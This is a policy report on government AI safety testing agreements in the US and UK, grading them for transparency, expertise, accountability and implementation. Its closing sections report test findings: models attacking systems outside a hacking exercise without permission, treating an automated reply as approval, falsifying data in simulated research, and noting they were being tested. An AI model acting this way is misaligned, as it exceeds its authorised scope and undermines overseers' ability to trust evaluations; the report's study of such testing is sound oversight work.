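# Judging government AI safety testing agreements by transparency, expertise, accountability and implementation

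## Government testing agreements and the four questions asked of them

A government testing agreement is a voluntary written arrangement under which a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) lets a government body test its models. It is usually a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do but lacks the force of an ordinary contract. The agreements cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Government testers look for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological or chemical weapon. They prefer to test a model before its public release, which is called pre-deployment testing, because the company can still change the model or hold it back if they find a problem.

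Outsiders find it hard to judge whether such an agreement achieves much, since companies enter it voluntarily and the public knows the American ones mainly from press releases. In *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, Stephanie Haven (2024), then a technology policy fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed four questions for judging these agreements. She applied them to the first American agreements, which were then three weeks old. Governments and companies have since made several more.

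In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is mainly responsible for the testing. It is a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither agency is a regulator or can force a company to hand over an unreleased model, so they can test models before release only through agreements with the companies.

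Both agencies have changed their names. The British government founded its institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American agency began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, though FedScoop judged in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that the agency's primary role stayed "more or less the same". By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The likely reason is that Trump ordered federal agencies that September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells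 federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the tasks that Lutnick's department gave CAISI. CAISI is to write guidelines for the security of AI systems, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. It is also to assess foreign systems, including any hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and to coordinate its methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The last task is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes CAISI, in a small way, an advocate for the industry it tests.

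### Why a company signs, and what a government gains

No law obliges a company to sign. When Microsoft joined in May 2026, Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that good tests show whether a system works as intended and help the company stay ahead of criminal misuse, and that rigorous testing is essential to trust, as Fox Business reported in *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A signatory would probably say this whatever its private motives were, but testing does have a practical benefit. People with security clearances know things about weapons and intrusions that a company's own staff cannot easily learn, so if they try its model, they may find a weakness the company would otherwise have missed.

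Pressure is a second reason. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) about the executive order of June 2026 warned developers that taking part, though formally optional, might be close to compulsory because staying out could invite national-security scrutiny and damage their reputations. The timing of the May 2026 agreements also suggests pressure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, they came one day after reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Nobody has shown a causal link, but a company that already submits its models can argue that a legal requirement is unnecessary.

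Companies also care who does the testing. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI safety specialists at the center of any cyber testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). OpenAI had worked with those specialists for two years and now faced several security agencies at once, so the request makes sense.

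A company has to weigh these gains against the risk of a leak. The lawyers on Mondaq advised developers to settle in advance what materials they would share, who would receive them, and how the government would protect trade secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it).

The government mainly gains knowledge, and gains it before the public does. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, lists among their purposes giving the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and where international competition stands. Early knowledge of a model's hacking skills also gives network defenders some time to repair their networks. Haven saw a longer-term benefit as well, which is that an agency with practice in testing models will be ready if testing ever becomes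 a routine part of development.

### From the British pledge to the American memoranda

The British arrangements came first. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading laboratories pledged to share models with UK AISI. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain that year, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that testing should address the potentially harmful capabilities of AI models. According to Haven, by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept the pledge, while OpenAI had shared models that were already on the market and it was uncertain whether it had shared any before launch. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told Politico that April that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI in May 2026, alongside its American one.

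The first American agreements date from August 29, 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Some later accounts wrongly place the agreements in 2025, possibly because NIST's page also lists an update on February 4, 2025, next to the original date.

Each memorandum set up a framework for CAISI, then still called the AI Safety Institute, to receive major new models before and after their public release. The parties would jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. CAISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with UK AISI, which had shared test results with CAISI that summer. NIST announced no number of models, minimum testing time or schedule for the framework.

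NIST presented the memoranda as building on Biden's executive order on AI and on voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to his administration. Trump repealed the order after he took office in January 2025, but the agreements survived because both sides chose to continue them. In May 2026, CAISI still had no permanent basis in law. Tom's Hardware noted that lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one but had passed none.

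On May 5, 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It said they built on "previously announced partnerships", which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST did not identify the earlier partners in the release. Fox Business took them to be the same three companies. Tom's Hardware named OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits the record better because those were the two companies in the 2024 announcement.

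The announcement of 2026 differs from the earlier one in more than its list of companies. In 2024 NIST wrote of safety research and of safe and trustworthy AI; in 2026 its subject was national security. Four features of the newer arrangement are concrete enough to check:

- Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that limit what a released model will do, and safeguards-off access lets testers find out what the model is capable of underneath them.
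- The agreements support testing in classified environments. The task list of June 2025 had mentioned only unclassified evaluations, so CAISI's work has widened.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes.
- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some of them on advanced models that their developers had not yet released.

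Two of these points are weaker than they first appear. "Frequently" describes the developers' usual practice, which they could change without breaking a commitment. The figure of 40 seems to include assessments of models already on the market as well as tests before release, and NIST did not say how many of each there were.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of it concerns defending government networks. It also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury where agencies and companies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 covers model testing and sets up a second track alongside CAISI's agreements.

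The background was Mythos, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026 to only about 50 organizations because of its skill at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. On the day of the order, the company announced an expansion to about 200. The term "trusted partner", used throughout section 3, refers to an organization that receives a powerful model early in this kind of staged release, so that it can repair its own systems before attackers have a comparable tool.

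Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. A model that exceeds a threshold in this process becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, decides whether each model qualifies, in consultation with other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may be unable to work out for itself whether its model exceeds the threshold.

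The other piece of work was a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners. Confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual-property and nondisclosure rules protect the model while the government has it.

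The 30-day period of government access comes before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before any public release, and section 3 sets no interval between the two releases. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that grants access for two days stays within the terms. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days. The lawyers on Mondaq considered the cut the most significant change in the final version and saw it as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. They also observed that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although the choice gives the government a say in who receives a powerful model first.

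A final clause bars reading section 3 as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only that section, so Congress could still legislate and a president could sign another order. For now, a developer may ignore the framework, or take part and then release its model whatever the testers think.

Under section 3, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and the Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST. The section does not mention CAISI. This makes OpenAI's August request easier to understand.

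The 60 days ended on August 1. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that talks on the next steps had begun and that a White House official said on August 3 that the administration had finished the framework by its deadline. Officials invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to a meeting on August 4 and did not publish the details of the tests. The timing was awkward for the industry because OpenAI and Anthropic had both just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

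### Risks and companies covered

The two American tracks cover different risks. NIST's 2024 announcement mentions "a range of risk areas", and its 2026 announcement mentions capabilities and risks that bear on national security, but neither lists specific risks. CAISI's June 2025 task list does, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording allows for other risks, whereas the executive order's threshold depends on cyber capability alone. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall within CAISI's remit but outside the order.

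Neither text mentions the risk that a model will act against the wishes of the people who run it. Companies do test for this. Meta's safety framework, for example, lists loss of control as one of its three categories of catastrophic risk, alongside chemical and biological risks and cyber risks. The omission matters more after the break-ins of 2026, because testing whether a model can break into a network does not show whether it will do so unasked.

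Five companies have signed agreements with CAISI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. xAI has since been renamed SpaceXAI, and Musk has agreed to rename it again, to SpaceXSI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Meta had not signed when the agreements of May 2026 came out, although Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier laboratory now took part. Seven weeks later, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that officials had been pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models, and that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed. Meta's response, quoted in the title of Hale's (2026) *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggested that it was close to signing, but no report of a signature has followed.

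Meta's absence from the agreements leaves a significant gap in outside testing. In July 2026 the company released Muse Spark 1.1 in its own products and to outside developers. Meta admitted in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that, without safeguards, it could not rule out that the model met its "high risk" threshold in cyber and chemical-biological risk, both fields that CAISI tests. It released the model after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". By Meta's figures, the model was well behind its rivals at hacking. It solved 59 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of cyber skills, against 82 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On several biological and chemical tests it was about level with GPT-5.5. An outside check would have been most useful for the biological and chemical results and for the safeguards.

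Meta did sign a White House accord on how AI firms should police themselves, joining Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Musk's company in September 2026. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that the signatories agreed at a December meeting to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027. None of these steps gives government testers access to a model, so the accord is not a testing agreement. The companies involved also differ. Microsoft has a testing agreement but was not among the accord's signatories at the December meeting. Nvidia was there, but neither of NIST's announcements mentions it.

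### The four questions and where they come from

Haven's first question, on transparency, is "How much information will the companies actually share?" By information she meant mainly the model itself, and she cited the British record, in which one pledge had led to different degrees of access at different companies. She discussed what the public gets to know under another heading.

The next question concerns expertise: "Does the government agency have the necessary capabilities to evaluate these complex systems?" A company may hand over everything at no risk to itself if the agency's staff cannot use what they receive. Haven worried about recruitment because leading researchers in private companies could earn close to $1 million a year, far more than a government agency could offer.

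On accountability, she asked, "What happens if safety issues are identified?" NIST's 2024 announcement did not specify consequences for a company that disregarded a test result, or define which results would call for action. She judged the agreements weakest on this point.

The fourth question, implementation, is the broadest: "Can this agreement be effectively operationalized in practice?" Haven broke it down into practical problems. The two sides need a secure way to share a model. The company has to fit government testing into its product schedule, and the agency has to hire enough people to keep up. Someone must decide whether testers and developers talk throughout the testing, which makes it more thorough and more expensive, or the company submits a model and waits. Both sides also have to report on safety without revealing trade secrets or material that bears on national security.

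Haven wrote that she drew the questions from the history of American safety testing and from her own work on governance strategy for a technology company that dealt with outside regulators. In industries such as transportation and aviation, she wrote, enforceable standards had built trust and improved safety. She did not name the company there, but according to her biographical note, she led trust and safety operations for elections and international conflicts at Meta, where she also developed external governance mechanisms.

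These origins affect how far readers can rely on the questions. They are an experienced practitioner's checklist. Haven did not derive them by comparing successful agreements with failed ones, and in September 2024 there were hardly any to compare. The first source also sets a high standard, because aviation regulators have legal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack, so a voluntary agreement will almost inevitably look poor on accountability. That result is fair as a measure of how much protection an agreement gives, but it would be less fair as a criticism of the agency that signed it, which had no power to offer anything stronger.

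The questions also need adjusting for the events of 2026. Haven asked about "the government agency", meaning CAISI. Under Executive Order 14409 the NSA decides which models qualify, so the question about expertise now applies to two agencies with different skills. The question about accountability is also harder to answer, because the process in Section 3 runs from designation to government access and then to access for trusted partners, with no step for a model that the testers think nobody should release.

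## How to gather the evidence and grade an agreement

Haven's questions are short, but most of the documents that would answer them are secret, and much of what the agencies and companies do publish is vague. Anyone who wants to judge an agreement has to piece the evidence together, in five steps:

1. Obtain the text of the agreement, or the nearest substitute.
2. List what the parties promised on each criterion.
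3. Collect evidence of what they did.
4. Grade the promise and the practice separately.
5. Record what outsiders cannot know.

### Finding the text

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is online in full, so the first step is easy. Most of it concerns public services and scientific research. On testing, Google DeepMind is to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum runs for 36 months. It contains no deadline for handing over a model, no procedure for handling findings and no consequence for ignoring them.

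A published text may cover only part of an arrangement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a separate research memorandum with the company and mentions the two organisations' existing work on testing frontier models. The detailed terms of that testing may be in an unpublished document.

The American memoranda are harder to obtain. Haven noted in 2024 that the full text was not public, and the nearest substitutes are NIST's announcements from 2024 and 2026. Each announcement is one party's summary, so a term missing from it may still be in the memorandum.

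A reader can also request the text of an agreement. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires American agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, used it to request the voluntary framework that the White House had finished under Executive Order 14409. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had disclosed neither the document nor a starting date. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) is a useful template for other requests. The group asked for the complete text, the companies taking part or under consideration, and the legal authority behind the framework. It also asked the agencies to release any parts they could separate from the secret ones and to provide an index describing each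 record they withheld.

The request has produced little so far. The group sued on September 1, 2026, and its counsel swore that day that no agency had produced a record (El-Mallawany, 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*). On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known outlet, but it cites the government's letter and index. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. That entry supports the White House's claim that it met its August 1 deadline, but it doesn't describe the framework's terms.

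The government cited three exemptions for the seven pages, including Exemption 1, which covers classified information. Yet officials had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that even when materials are unclassified, the administration was not "going to broadcast them to everyone". Outsiders cannot tell whether only part of the document is classified, the August remark was imprecise, or there is some other explanation.

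The Intercept (2026) had more success with a lawsuit under the same act. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the Defense Department's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts are not testing agreements, but the case shows that a request about the same companies can succeed.

### Listing the promises

The next step is to sort the promises by criterion. Access to models belongs under transparency, and staff, tools and classified facilities belong under expertise. The response to a finding belongs under accountability, and timetables and handover procedures belong under implementation.

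The verbs in an agreement deserve attention. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* includes advice from a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which makes companies accept security conditions on foreign investments. Government lawyers there would replace "believe" and "should" with "will" or "shall", the negotiator wrote, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a clause that used the first two. In the White House accord of September 2026, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt controls and audits, and "will" appears only where they undertake to meet regularly.

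The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is similarly loose. Cooperation with UK AISI "may include" a new program for sharing technical information, so OpenAI could share nothing new without breaking the terms. A promise with a firm verb can also be vague. The Google DeepMind memorandum promises "priority technical access" without specifying which models UK AISI receives, how early, or ahead of whom. A promise is specific if a reader can describe an event that would break it. It can be specific without being legally binding, and the lack of legal force counts under accountability.

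### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest. A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.

| Evidence | What a reader can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement text | What the parties promised | Whether they kept the promise |
| 2. Agency report | Which model the testers had, how they tested it and what they found | What the company held back, and what it did with the results |
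| 3. Company system card | What the company admits about the model and claims to have changed | Results that the company left out |
| 4. Sworn testimony | What the witness did or saw | Anything the witness knows only from others |
| 5. Press report with a named source | What an identifiable person or office claims | Whether the claim is true |
| 6. Press report with an unnamed source | What may be worth checking | Who is speaking, and why |

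The ranking is a default, and a detailed item can outweigh a vague one from a higher row. A tester's sworn account of a specific finding would be better evidence than a system card with one sentence about outside testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed outside testing as of December 2025, found that some system cards mentioned evaluators without naming them and that cards often left out the testing methods. A statement that "external experts" tested a model therefore does not establish that a government agency did. A system card is more convincing when the company admits something unfavorable to itself, or when the agency separately describes the same finding.

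An oath adds weight only to what the witness knows firsthand. El-Mallawany submitted the requests herself, so her declaration is good evidence of how the agencies answered them. Her account of the framework comes from press reports and is no more reliable than those reports. She also works for one side in the lawsuit.

News articles often mix sources of different quality. In one Associated Press article, two unnamed former officials said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and a named policy specialist made a general argument for nonpartisan experts. Quoting her by name doesn't make the claim about the White House better sourced. One official's remark also counts as a single source, even if several outlets repeat it.

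### Treating silence

When an agency publishes nothing about a model, it may not have tested the model, may have found no problem, or may have found one it cannot discuss. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to the Associated Press, and Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. CAISI may well have kept testing, but the best evidence of its work ends when the reports do, so a grade for practice should include the date of the latest evidence behind it.

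An outright refusal justifies more suspicion. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, in line with established auditing standards. The same principle makes sense for a government that refuses to release an agreement, but its justification needs to be examined. The White House has argued that tests bearing on national security may contain classified information. That is a good reason to withhold test questions or a capability threshold, but a much weaker reason to withhold the names of the participating companies or the legal authority for the scheme.

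A reader should give the lowest grade that fits the public evidence, and add a question mark if someone has withheld a relevant record. A plain 0 means the reader has seen the relevant documents and found nothing in them, while "0?" means an answer may exist but outsiders cannot see it.

### The grading scale

The grades run from 0 to 3, on a scale created for this report. Nobody has validated the scale, and another reader could reasonably set the boundaries between grades differently.

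| Grade | Promise | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the criterion | No evidence that anything happened |
| 1 | Stated, but unspecified | Someone states that it happened, without details to check |
| 2 | Specified at least once | Shown at least once, with details to check |
| 3 | Specified, and repeated in later agreements or renewals | Shown repeatedly, with details, on different models |

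Reports from unnamed sources alone cannot lift a grade above 1.

Promise and practice need separate grades because either can be better than the other. "Priority technical access" gets a 1 as a promise, no matter how many models UK AISI has tested. If the practice is much better than the promise, the arrangement depends on goodwill, and a new chief executive or minister could end it without breaking any commitment. If the promise is better, the parties have either failed to keep it or not yet had occasion to.

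### Why the four grades should stay separate

Averaging the four grades into one score can be misleading, because a test does good only if all four conditions hold. The testers must have enough access to see a serious problem (transparency) and enough skill to recognize it (expertise). The company must then act on the finding (accountability), and do so before release (implementation).

Suppose that a group of models has 100 serious problems. Testers see 90 percent of them and recognize 80 percent of those they see. Only 20 percent of the recognized problems lead to action, and 70 percent of the actions come in time. The company then fixes about 10 of the 100 before release:

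0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 0.10

The average of the four percentages is 65, which would suggest a fairly good arrangement, but it doesn't show where an improvement would help. If the company acted on 60 percent of the recognized problems, the number fixed in time would rise from 10 to about 30. Perfect access would raise it only to 11. Even with perfect access, expertise and timing, the company would fix just 20, because it would still ignore four out of five findings.

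These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, they probably affect each other. Earlier access, for example, would give the testers more time to recognize a problem and the company more time to fix it.

Multiplying the grades would be no better than averaging them, because the grades are ranks and a 2 does not mean twice as much protection as a 1. Multiplying would also overstate the harm of weak accountability for a government that mainly wants early warning, since that government benefits from a finding even if the company does nothing about it.

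### Comparison with the AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels that describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company's safety and security. They had mainly private auditors in mind because they doubt that most governments can keep enough specialists or adapt quickly enough. But a reader can apply the levels to government tests too.

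| Level | Time and access | What auditors may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, through the kind of interface that outside programmers use, and some internal information | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least; partial access to the model's inner workings, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
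| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 the authors considered level 1 the peak of existing practice. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more.

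The levels are most useful for interpreting a clean result. Executive Order 14409 allows at most 30 days' access, which is long enough for level 1 but too short for level 2. CAISI's access to models with safeguards off is closer to level 2, where auditors can remove all of a model's safeguards. A few weeks of deep access may reveal a great deal about one model, but it cannot rule out that the company has another, more dangerous one.

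Haven's questions can miss that possibility because she asked about the models a company submits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. They warn that a favorable result for a flagship product can mislead people about the company's other systems. The result can also go out of date when the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. An agreement could score 3 on all four criteria without addressing either problem. The levels also come with rules on auditor independence, which Haven's list lacks.

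A level does not depend on what the company does with the audit's result. An auditor could establish with very high confidence that a model's safeguards are poor, and the company could release it anyway. Brundage and colleagues recognize this. They expect companies to fix problems during an audit, and they write that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. Those incentives have to come from outside the scheme. Several of the authors work for organizations that test AI systems, so they stand to benefit if demand for audits grows.

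If an agency discloses how long it tested a model and what access it had, a reader can note the matching level beside the practice grades for transparency and expertise. To grade accountability, the reader still needs evidence of what the company did after the testing.

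## Transparency toward the testers

Haven's question about transparency mainly concerns what a company lets its testers see. Access ranges from an ordinary account on a released product to a desk in the company's offices. With one kind of access, testers may miss a problem that would be obvious with another. The table lists eight kinds, roughly from least to most revealing. Companies can grant any combination of them, so a tester may be able to read a model's reasoning without seeing the model with its safeguards off.

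| Access | What a tester can learn | What the tester still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The released product | What any customer can get the model to do | Problems early enough to change the release |
| 2. A near-final version before release | How the model behaves while the company can still fix it | What the model could do if it did not refuse |
| 3. A version with safeguards off | What the model is able and inclined to do | Why it acted as it did |
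| 4. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer | Whether it suspected a test or knowingly ignored an instruction | Abilities that appear only after more training |
| 5. Fine-tuning rights, meaning permission to train the model further | How much a determined user could add to its abilities or strip from its safeguards | What the company already knows |
| 6. Internal test results and training information | Whether the model had met the test questions before, and what problems the company found | Whether the company's account is complete |
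| 7. The model's weights | How the model works inside, in tests that the company cannot watch | The company's other models |
| 8. Staff inside the company | How the company uses and supervises its models, including unreleased ones | Anything that employees deliberately hide |

### What each kind of access adds

An agency needs no agreement to test a product that is already on sale, so a company that offers only access to such a product gives the agency nothing new. However, Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products.

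Access is more useful when it comes early. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers usually query a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, through the kind of interface that outside programmers use. But the company has normally trained that version to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that it refused to use it.

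OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which refusals made the model's ability hard to measure. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that is hard to find in print. The experts' benchmark was 80 percent. Astra refused many of the questions and scored 63 percent, but when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. Testing a version that did not refuse would have narrowed the range between these scores, which fall well below and well above the experts' benchmark.

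The company can provide such a version in two ways. It can switch off its classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The model may still refuse, because it was trained to. To avoid this, the company has to supply a "helpful-only" version, trained to go along with almost any request. A statement that safeguards were "off" or "reduced" may refer to either.

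OpenAI gave the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio the ordinary pre-release model with the classifiers off, a helpful-only version, and two configurations with safeguards in place. This is a good combination because testers need access without safeguards to measure the danger and access with safeguards to find out whether they work.

Reading a model's reasoning traces can change how testers interpret a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, ran a simulated research task on Astra and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing, and at the highest effort setting Astra wrote about being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's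 alignment in either direction. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo might well have reported a success.

Fine-tuning rights matter because an attacker who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can retrain it. OpenAI concedes that its own and its partners' tests give only a lower bound on Astra's abilities, and it lists fine-tuning among the things that might reveal more. UK AISI studied how retraining affects safeguards in open protein models, whose developers had kept dangerous material out of the training data. It judged this safeguard effective, but not necessarily durable once someone fine-tunes the model.

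Information about training also helps testers avoid overestimating a model that has already seen the test problems. UK AISI estimated that Astra, without writing down any reasoning, could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under four minutes. UK AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high because some of the problems could have been in its training data. Outsiders can't check the training data for this, but the company can. When OpenAI was concerned about the same problem in one of its own hacking tests, it built a new version using only software flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

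Testers have the most freedom with a single model when they have its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and UK AISI has tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese companies. The odd result under the voluntary system is that UK AISI can examine the internals of a model whose developer has made no commitments to it, but may only be able to query an American partner's model remotely.

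### What the agencies are known to have received

CAISI's access to the models is hard to determine. When NIST announced the agreements of May 2026, it did not say which models and versions CAISI had received with safeguards reduced or removed, or how long CAISI had them. It also did not say whether, for testing in classified environments, companies deliver their model weights to a government facility or provide a secure connection to their own computers.

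The early record was better. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December, and UK AISI lists both as pre-deployment evaluations.

More is known about what UK AISI has received since then. In November 2025 it described tests of three Anthropic models, including a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that neither company sold, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. UK AISI has also tested how frontier companies supervise their own AI agents, by attacking the internal systems that monitor them.

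The system card for GPT-6 Astra is unusually informative about the limits of access. UK AISI could read at least some of the model's raw reasoning. It also received summaries of the reasoning through the customer interface, but up to 80 percent of these were missing from long simulated cyber runs. UK AISI had planned to use such summaries to monitor models during its cyber tests, so the gap affected the safety of the testing as well as its quality. It did not finish testing how easily a monitor could follow Astra through long tasks, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI published these complaints in its own card, which makes them more credible. The card does not state how many days UK AISI spent on these questions.

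### GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers

In September 2026 UK AISI published a result that it could hardly have obtained from the public version of a model. It tested whether Astra would attack computers without permission. The testers gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise and made it appear that earlier attempts had failed and that someone had left the internet connection on by accident. There was no connection, and other language models simulated the response to everything Astra did, so Astra could not reach any real system.

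Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). UK AISI had access to Astra before its release, with the cyber classifiers turned off. OpenAI designs its standard safeguards to block this kind of behavior, so testers with only the public version would mostly have measured the classifiers.

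Access to Astra's reasoning also mattered. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who saw only Astra's actions might have attributed them to a misunderstanding.

OpenAI's own test had ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in the opposite order from UK AISI's. It gave the models very hard hacking problems and let them cheat by attacking a system outside the task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. On this and other evidence, OpenAI called Astra better aligned than Sol. Both tests left out the cyber safeguards, but they used different situations, so both may be accurate. OpenAI itself cautioned that a rate of zero in one test did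 not prove that Astra would respect limits elsewhere. If UK AISI had not been able to run its own test on the unprotected model, the public would have had only OpenAI's reassuring result.

The 29.2 percent does not measure how often the released product would attack a stranger's system, since the product has its safeguards on. The wording of the task also made a large difference. In earlier results published in OpenAI's system card, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. UK AISI was still doing follow-up experiments at that point, so the 12 percent and the later 29.2 percent may not measure the same thing.

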